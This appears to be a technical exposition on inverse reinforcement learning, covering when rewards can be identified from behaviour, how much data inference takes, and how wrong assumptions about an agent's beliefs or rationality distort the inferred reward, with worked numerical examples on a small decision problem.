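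Economists had this result almost twenty years earlier. In their *dynamic discrete choice* models, the agent receives a private random bonus for each action at each step and takes the action with the highest total, rather than randomising. If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices look exactly like those of a soft-optimal agent to anyone who can't see the bonuses. Kang (2026) proves this equivalence in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, and credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) with showing that rewards in these models are identifiable only up to a function of the state, which is the same shaping ambiguity.

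### Watching the agent under other conditions

The formula can't separate an action's immediate reward from the later rewards it leads to, but an observer can do so by changing how much weight the later rewards get.

Suppose the same expert appears in the fork with two discount factors. At γ = 0.9 it goes Up 62.5% of the time, and at γ = 0.5 only 57%. Its choices in s1 and s2 don't change, since the episode ends after them. The log-odds of Up over Down, multiplied by τ, equal

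r(s0, Up) − r(s0, Down) + γ[V(s1) − V(s2)].

This comes to 0.255 in the first case and 0.142 in the second, a difference of 0.113. The discount factors differ by 0.4, so V(s1) − V(s2) must be 0.113/0.4, or about 0.283. Subtracting 0.9 × 0.283 from 0.255 leaves zero, so Up and Down have the same reward. The observer can also work out that action a has the same reward in s1 as in s2.

Two constants are still undetermined, one added to both rewards in s0 and the other added to all four rewards in s1 and s2. Every episode collects each constant exactly once, so neither can affect any choice in the fork.

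Cao and colleagues prove that, in many worlds, the policies of two experts with the same reward determine that reward up to an additive constant, provided the experts' discount factors or dynamics differ enough. Whether they differ enough depends on a set of linear equations, with one equation for each state and action and two unknowns per state. The condition tends to hold when actions have varied effects. But if the equations are nearly degenerate, small errors in the estimated policy cause large errors in the inferred reward. In the fork example, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 would multiply any error in the log-odds by 50.

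A deadline can replace the second discount factor, because an agent's choices change as the deadline approaches. The reward must stay the same at every step, and the observer must know any terminal reward. Cao and colleagues show that in a deterministic world where the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, d + 1 steps are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already given necessary and sufficient conditions for deterministic worlds, along with efficient tests.

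Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, give a polynomial-time test for whether the reward is identifiable that also works when transitions are random. They applied it to a 5 × 5 grid with 15 steps, where moves sometimes fail and may leave the agent in place. The reward was identifiable up to a constant, but not after they removed the possibility of staying put. This is probably because the agent then alternates between black and white squares, as on a checkerboard, so adding one constant to the rewards on black squares and another to those on white squares would not affect any choice.

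An experimenter who can design the agent's world needs surprisingly few trials. Amin and Singh's method works for an ordinary optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state:

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the partner. Its choices show which state in each pair pays more. Repeat with the winners until one state is left, and find the worst state in the same way.
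2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α by halving the interval until the agent is nearly indifferent.

Each trial involves all the states at once. With 1,000 states, fewer than 30 environments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

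Real experimenters can rarely rearrange a world so freely. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and selection rule they tried had a maximum error above 5. They propose choosing each new maze to rule out as much of the feasible set as possible in the worst case. This greedy method needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as much.

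### Adding assumptions about the reward

If new observations aren't available, the observer can assume something about the reward. One common assumption is that it depends on the state and not on the action. A soft-optimal agent's preference between two actions can then come only from where they lead:

τ ln [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] v(s′), summed over next states s′.

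Cao and colleagues show that this fixes the reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions v are the only ones that make the right-hand side zero for every state and pair of actions. In a deterministic world, one can check this by linking any two states that the agent can reach in one step from the same state. The reward is fixed up to a constant if and only if these links connect all the states, directly or through others.

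The expert's behaviour can also refute the assumption that the reward ignores actions. In the fork, the expert picks a over b in s2 88% of the time, although both actions end the episode. No such reward can explain this preference.

*Adversarial IRL*, a popular machine learning method, relies on this assumption. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from a learning agent's, and builds the classifier's score from a reward part and a shaping part, hoping that training will separate them. Kang shows that this separation is guaranteed only if the reward ignores actions, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and well covered by the data, and training reaches an exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

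Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state instead. In John Rust's well-known model of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. Call the action c. The formula for the reward then becomes an equation for V alone:

V(s) = r(s, c) − τ ln π(c | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, c) V(s′), summed over next states s′.

This has one solution, by the usual contraction argument, and V then determines all the other rewards. For example, if the observer knows that the reward for b in s2 is 0, then V(s2) is −0.5 ln 0.119, or about 1.06. The reward for a in s2 is therefore 1.06 + 0.5 ln 0.881 = 1, which is correct.

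If the assumed rewards are wrong, the inferred rewards can be wrong too. Suppose the observer correctly sets the rewards for Down and for b in s2 to 0, but also sets the reward for b in s1 to 0, when its true reward is 1. The calculation then gives a reward of 0 for a in s1 and 0.9 for Up. These rewards fit the policy perfectly, so the observer could not detect the mistake from any amount of data from the fork.

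*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) more generally allows the observer to fix any weighted average of the rewards in each state, such as the average over all actions or the average result of standard medical care. This helps if no single action has a known reward, or if the expert rarely takes the one that does. Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If no combination of the features is constant across all states and actions, even the leftover constant may disappear.

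### How much data it takes

All these results assume a known policy, but a real observer has to estimate it from demonstrations. Recent work shows that this can be fairly straightforward. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* first trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions, which gives ln π, and then solves a linear Bellman equation by regression. In experiments, this method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier one that depends on a fixed action, and it stayed accurate as the number of actions grew.

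*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* also estimates the policy first, but then uses least squares to select one of the rewards that fit. It gives error bounds for an expert observed over one continuous run, where successive observations aren't independent. The paper describes the selected reward only as a representative of those that fit. An estimate can converge to this representative without getting closer to the expert's actual reward.

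Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) give the fastest rates in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume a fixed number of steps and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. With n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights and the excess KL divergence between the expert's behaviour and the learned policy's both shrink in proportion to 1/n. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank only as 1/√n, so cutting the bound to a tenth took 100 times as many demonstrations instead of 10 times as many. Methods that copy the expert's policy directly already had a 1/n guarantee. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that in deterministic worlds where some reward of this form explains the expert exactly, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor. With random transitions, it isn't known whether any efficient algorithm achieves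 the best possible rate.

The error measure counts errors more heavily for features that affect behaviour more. The estimated weight of a combination of features that hardly affects behaviour can therefore be far off even when the measured error is small. If a combination has no effect at all, such as one that amounts to shaping, the data never determine its weight.

### Whether the remaining ambiguity matters

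An observer doesn't need the exact reward if every reward that fits the data would lead to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues count a data source as good enough for a given use if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also produce the same result in that use. They catalogue what various sources leave undetermined about the reward, which may depend on the next state as well as the current state and action.

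| What the observer has | What stays unknown |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Q-values for one policy | how an action's average reward is divided among its possible next states |
| A soft-optimal policy at a known temperature | the same division, and potential shaping |
| All the optimal policies | anything that leaves the same actions optimal |

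Each source in the table leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as the one above it. All four determine which actions are optimal, so any of them is enough to find an optimal policy in the same world.

The first row assumes that a person comparing two stretches makes more mistakes the closer their returns are. The frequency of mistakes then reveals the size of the difference in return. Perfect comparisons reveal only the order, so they can be less informative. For example, returns of 1.5, 1 and 0 have the same order as returns of 5, 1 and 0, but an even chance of the best or worst return is better than a certain return of 1 only in the second case. An observer with perfect comparisons may therefore be unable to find the optimal policy when outcomes are random.

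*Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves a stronger result for soft-optimal experts. If the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits the expert's policy. The simple reward τ ln π(a | s) is therefore as good as the true one for comparing policies.

### When the world changes

This guarantee fails if someone uses the inferred reward in another world. Suppose action a in s2 now gives a reward of 0.5, so Up is worth 0.9 and Down 0.45 in the fork. The observer infers a reward that differs from the true one by shaping with Φ(s1) = 5, and stores it as a table with one number for each state and action. The table has rewards of 4.5 for Up, 0 for Down, and −4 for both actions in s1, and its rewards in s2 are the true ones. In the original fork, these rewards give the correct values of 0.9 for Up and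 0.45 for Down.

Now swap the destinations, so that Up leads to s2 and Down leads to s1.

| Action | True value after the swap | Value from the stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.95 |
| Down | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6 |

An agent that maximised the stored reward would go Up and earn only half of what it could have. The 4.5 offset the effect of arriving in s1, where the rewards are now too low by 5, but the table attached it to the action Up, which no longer leads to s1.

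A change in the discount factor can do similar harm. With Φ(s1) = −5, the stored reward is −4.5 for Up and 6 for each action in s1. At γ = 0.5, Up appears to be worth −1.5 and Down 0.25, but Up is actually worth 0.5 and Down 0.25.

If the observer had stored Φ itself and recalculated the shaping for the new dynamics, Down would have received the 4.5 and its value would have been correct. But the observer doesn't know Φ, since that would require knowing the true reward. Storing a reward for each next state doesn't solve the problem either. The original fork contains no step from s0 to s1 by way of Down, so a reward of 100 or −100 for that step fits the expert's behaviour equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a data source gives no more information than Q-values do, one can choose any average rewards for the actions whose effects have changed and find a reward function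 that has those averages and fits the data. This result requires rewards that depend on the next state, but the stored table shows that transfer can fail without them.

### Checking the intended use

Most reward-learning algorithms pick one reward from the feasible set and then treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this gives no estimate of how badly the choice might turn out. They propose measuring the loss in the intended use for every reward that fits, and choosing the output whose greatest loss is smallest. If even that loss is too large, the data aren't informative enough for the purpose. Together with the identifiability results, this suggests a procedure:

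1. State the later use, including its dynamics, its discount factor and the loss one could accept.
2. Describe every reward that fits, using the linear inequalities for an optimal expert or the formula with a free v for a soft-optimal one.
3. Find the reward in that set for which the proposed policy does worst.
4. If the loss is acceptable, go ahead. If not, look for an observation or a justified assumption that removes the harmful rewards, or accept the policy with the smallest worst-case loss.

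For the swapped fork and a soft-optimal expert, the check takes one line. Under a reward shaped by Φ, the lead of Up over Down after the swap is

1.8 × [Φ(s1) − Φ(s2)] − 0.45.

Up's true lead over Down is −0.45, but Up is better under any reward with Φ(s1) more than 0.25 above Φ(s2). The rewards that fit therefore imply different best actions, so the observer shouldn't rely on any of them yet. Watching the expert at a second discount factor would show that Up and Down give the same reward, which forces Φ(s1) and Φ(s2) to be equal. Down is then better by 0.45 under every remaining reward.

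The same evidence may not be enough to identify the best action if the transitions change. Suppose that Up ended the episode immediately and Down still led to s2. Down would be worth 0.45 and Up 0. But even with the second discount factor, the observer knows the rewards for s1 and s2 only up to a constant, and if that constant were −1, Down would appear to be worth 0.45 less than Up. The observer would need one more fact to determine the constant, such as the actual reward for a in s2.

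## When the agent's beliefs and rationality are unknown too

To infer a reward in the swapped fork, the observer had to know how the expert chose its actions and where the expert thought those actions would lead. With people, the observer knows neither. Someone who picks b in s2 may like b or may have made a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward and a *planner*, which is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and reward pair fits the behaviour if the planner, applied to the reward, returns the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so further observation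 can't help.

### Five explanations of one policy

In the fork with a reward of 0.1 for Down and 0 for b in s1, the only optimal policy goes Down and picks a everywhere else. All of these pairs fit it:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: maximises expected discounted reward | the original reward |
| Anti-rational: minimises expected discounted reward | the original reward with every sign reversed |
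| Indifferent: follows this policy whatever the reward | zero everywhere, or anything else |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for the rest |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for the rest |

The indifferent planner alone shows that every reward fits every policy. The anti-rational planner is more worrying for anyone who wants to help the agent. A helper who believed in the reversed reward would make the agent go Up and pick b, because under that reward the return would be 0 instead of −1. If the agent was rational, this would reduce its actual return from 1 to 0.

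Caution can't fully protect the helper either. For any policy, the helper's loss under a reward R is the best possible return minus its own return. Under −R, its loss is its own return minus the worst possible return, both measured by R. The two losses add up to the gap between the best and worst returns, so one of them must be at least half the gap. If the fork's rewards can be anything from −1 to 1, the gap can be 3.8, so under some reward the helper loses at least 1.9. If it tossed a coin in every state, it could lose 2.35.

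Amin and Singh's method of watching the agent in redesigned worlds doesn't help here, because in every world an anti-rational agent with the reversed reward behaves like a rational agent with the original reward.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program, as AIXI's prior does. Every pair yields the policy by a short operation, applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs each take only a few more instructions to build from the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. Reversing the signs in a planner and its reward is also a short operation, so the anti-rational pair is about as simple as the rational one.

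As with AIXI, the choice of programming language matters, and the argument assumes a reasonable one. Penalising slow programs makes little difference. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also makes little difference, because the greedy planner and a reward of zero are both very simple.

They also argue that the right pair is more complex than the policy, because it records which choices are biased and by how much. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of those people's preferences has to include the size of each distortion. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what is rational, so this information doesn't seem to follow from behaviour by any simple rule.

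Armstrong and Mindermann call this last claim a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is very complex, so showing that the right pair is complex doesn't show that it is more complex than the policy. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour computes a reward and passes it to a flawed planner. That would rule out the indifferent and greedy pairs. It probably wouldn't rule out the reversed pair, because a program that minimises the negated reward is as short as one that maximises the reward.

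*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. A reward and its reverse also make the same predictions about the agent, but they call for opposite kinds of help.

### What could separate the pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs that observation alone can't supply about what people want or what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. If the observer assumes that the agent is better off with a than with b in s2, that rules out the reversed reward and the zero reward. It doesn't rule out the greedy pair, or an indifferent planner with any reward that favours a in s2. To exclude those, the observer also has to assume that the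 agent looks ahead and responds to its reward.

Data about how the agent reaches its decisions can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be relying on his manner. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. If we could read her algorithm, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when this is above one half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half. Reading the algorithm only distinguishes the two cases if its variables mean what their names suggest, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a program.

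A third source of help is research on how people go wrong. Many people discount *hyperbolically*, for example by dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + 0.22t. In the delayed fork, waiting in s2 leads to a prize of 1.2. Suppose that b in s2 gives 1 at once and that going Down carries a penalty of 0.005. From s0, such a person values Down followed by waiting at about 0.828 (1.2/1.44 − 0.005) and Up at about 0.820 (1/1.22), so the person goes Down. In s2, however, the person values waiting at about 0.984 (1.2/1.22), so they give in and take the immediate reward of 1.

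The person has now given up 0.005 for something that Up would have provided without that loss. An observer who assumed ordinary discounting would have to conclude that the person enjoys going Down, but one who knew about hyperbolic discounting could explain the behaviour with the true rewards.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies a similar confusion in driving, where people can't attend to everything at once. For comparison, it fits an ordinary IRL model that assumes unlimited attention and can include a reward bonus for driving over ice. Under this model, a driver who hasn't noticed the ice could look like one who likes it.

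Learning the planner from data is harder. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties.

### Beliefs trade off against utilities

Both versions of Alice are rational, but they want different things and estimate their chances of winning differently. An observer who sees only the call can't tell which version made it.

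Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem seems to solve this problem. In Savage's framework, an act assigns a consequence to every possible world, and the agent ranks all such acts. One axiom requires the ranking of two acts to depend only on the worlds where their consequences differ. If the ranking satisfies all the axioms, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, with a unique probability distribution and a utility that is unique apart from its unit and zero point. The probabilities come from bets. If the agent would rather win a prize in world A than the same prize in world B, it considers A more likely.

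But the agent might think B more likely and value the prize less there. Savage's uniqueness result holds only among representations in which a consequence has the same utility in every world. Choices that satisfy the axioms also fit utilities that vary between worlds.

In the one-step fork, suppose Up gives a reward of 1 in both worlds and Down gives 3 in A and 0 in B. One agent gives each world a probability of 0.5 and takes rewards at face value. Another gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, but multiplies its utilities by 0.625 in A and 2.5 in B.

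| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1 |
| Down | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.8 × 1.875 = 1.5 |

The two agents would agree about every other act too, because their choices depend only on the product of probability and utility, and 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5. Utilities can be adjusted in the same way for any beliefs that give both worlds some probability.

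We can't tell the agents apart by watching them learn. If both see the green light, which is more likely in A, Bayes' rule multiplies each product by the same likelihood for both agents, so they still make the same choices.

The difference matters to an adviser who knows more than the agent. Suppose the true probability of A is 0.6, and the adviser combines it with the agent's utilities. For the first agent, Down is worth 1.8 and Up is worth 1, so the adviser should recommend Down. For the second, Down is worth 0.6 × 1.875 = 1.125 and Up is worth 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.375, so the adviser should recommend Up. The right advice for the two agents differs whenever the true probability is between 1/3 and 2/3.

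We can learn more from an agent that can influence which world comes about. If these two agents were sure to receive 1 in either world, the first wouldn't care which world it was in, but the second would give something up to make A less likely, because receiving 1 in A is worth only 0.625 to it.

### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the agent ranks propositions, including propositions about its own acts, so acts and worlds aren't separate. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Evidential decision theory uses this form of expected value. Ethan Bolker proved the main uniqueness theorem for Jeffrey's theory.

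The ranking alone usually doesn't determine the probabilities here. Let P be the probability and V the desirability, on a scale where a proposition that is certain to be true has V = 0. For any proposition X, one can replace them with

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cV(X)) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X)),

where c is any number that keeps 1 + cV(X) positive for every X. The new desirability rises whenever the old one does, so the ranking stays the same. If A and B are equally likely and have desirabilities of 1 and −1, setting c to 0.6 gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and desirabilities of 0.625 and −2.5. These are the same multipliers as before.

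This freedom is still narrower than when utilities may vary arbitrarily between worlds, because two equally desirable possibilities keep their relative probabilities. It disappears if desirability is unbounded both above and below, because then only c = 0 keeps every probability positive.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

In an MDP, the agent's beliefs include the dynamics it expects. With 10 states and 4 actions, an observer learns 30 independent probabilities from a randomised policy, but the unknowns are 360 transition probabilities, 40 rewards and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust (2026) make a similar count in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of how economists and computer scientists approach the problem.

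Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs about the dynamics are correct. The observer can then estimate the dynamics from data. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. The opposite approach is to assume that the reward is known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that sets the reward to 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, their choices of where to serve reveal how they think each direction affects their chance of winning.

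The two approaches can also be combined by starting with a practice task whose reward is known. Suppose s1 is worth 1 and s2 is worth 0, and the expert is soft-optimal at γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.5. Up always leads to s1, but the expert thinks it does so only with probability p and otherwise leads to s2, as Down does. If the expert goes Up 67% of the time, p must be about 0.4. If s1 then holds a prize of unknown value instead, and the expert goes Up 81% of the time, the prize is worth about 2 to it. An observer who assumed rational expectations would estimate its value at 0.8.

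Siddharth Reddy and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to infer what people believe about a system's dynamics from tasks with known goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists their method among several that improve reward inference by modelling human uncertainty or suboptimality, and notes that they all assume a fixed human policy. If the expert learned during the second task that Up always works, the observer would mistake its growing confidence for an increased liking for the prize.

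Explicit models of belief can also help when people evaluate behaviour that they see only in part. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example with three states, two of which look the same to the evaluator. The evaluator knows the probabilities of moving between states and uses Bayes' rule to judge which sequence of states probably occurred. The evaluator's noisy comparisons then determine the return of every sequence up to a constant, provided the observer knows how the evaluator forms those beliefs.

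### What a wrong model of the agent does

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that if an IRL method's model of the agent is wrong, the reward it infers is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

Skalse and Abate work out which errors are harmless. They count a model as robust to an error if every reward that could be inferred with it from the agent's actual behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. For soft-optimal agents, the only harmless error is a wrong temperature. It just rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. The same is true of *Boltzmann-rational* agents, which choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q*/τ), using the ordinary Q* instead of the soft one. A model that assumes perfect optimality isn't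 robust to any error.

Even confusing the two kinds of noisy agent can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. In the original fork, Up and Down have the same Q*, so a Boltzmann-rational expert goes Up half the time. At τ = 0.5, a soft-optimal expert with the same reward would go Up 62% of the time. An observer who wrongly assumed the Boltzmann-rational expert was soft-optimal would therefore infer an extra reward of about 0.26 for Down.

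A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause much larger mistakes when large rewards almost cancel. Suppose going Up gives a reward of −90 and then 101 one step later, while going Down gives 0 and then 1. At γ = 0.9, Up is worth −90 + 90.9 = 0.9, the same as Down. An observer who knows everything except the reward of 101 can infer it from the agent's indifference. But if the observer thinks γ is 0.89, they will infer a reward of about 102.1. With that reward and the true γ, Up would appear to be worth about 1.9, more than twice as much as Down.

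Errors about the dynamics have a similar effect. A gamble that pays 99 with probability 1% and −1 otherwise is worth nothing on average. If the observer thinks the probability is 2%, it appears to be worth 1.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for all the standard models of the agent, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can produce a large error in the inferred reward. The discount factor result requires that the agent's actions have some effect on the next state. They measure how differently two rewards rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst-case error is always at least 0.5. A single reward can produce an error this large, but the error may be much smaller if the observer has good reason to believe that the rewards are moderate in size and don't nearly cancel.

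Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy. For example, an expert that goes Up 50.1% of the time and one that goes Up 49.9% of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. They acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which real agents are unlikely to have.

According to Skalse and Abate, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found experimentally in 2021 that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that more accurate models reduce these errors.

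### Checking which conclusions survive

An observer can consider several possible planners and sets of beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite results showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward and belief that fits the data. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly examines which actions an agent might take, given the world models consistent with its behaviour. Someone using an inferred reward can do a rough version of this by repeating the inference under different assumptions.

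This example uses the previous section's soft-optimal expert, which goes Up 62.5% of the time in the original fork and usually picks a in s2. The observer knows that a has the same reward in s1 as in s2, and wants to know what a perfect planner with γ = 0.9 should do. The assumptions in the first row are true, and each later row changes one of them.

| Assumption about the expert | Better action in s2 | Lead of Up over Down |
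|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal, τ = 0.5, γ = 0.9, correct beliefs | a | 0 |
| τ = 1 | a | 0 |
| γ = 0.5 | a | 0.11 |
| Never looks ahead | a | 0.26 |
| Boltzmann-rational | a | 0.26 |
| Thinks Up and Down each lead to the wrong state 25% of the time | a | 0.13 |
| Anti-rational, with the reward reversed | b | −0.9 |

The exact tie between Up and Down holds under a change of temperature but under none of the other changes, so the observer shouldn't rely on it. The conclusions that a is better in s2 and that Up is at least as good as Down hold under every change except the last. An observer who assumes that the expert isn't systematically working against its own interests can therefore recommend Up without deciding which of the other rows is correct.
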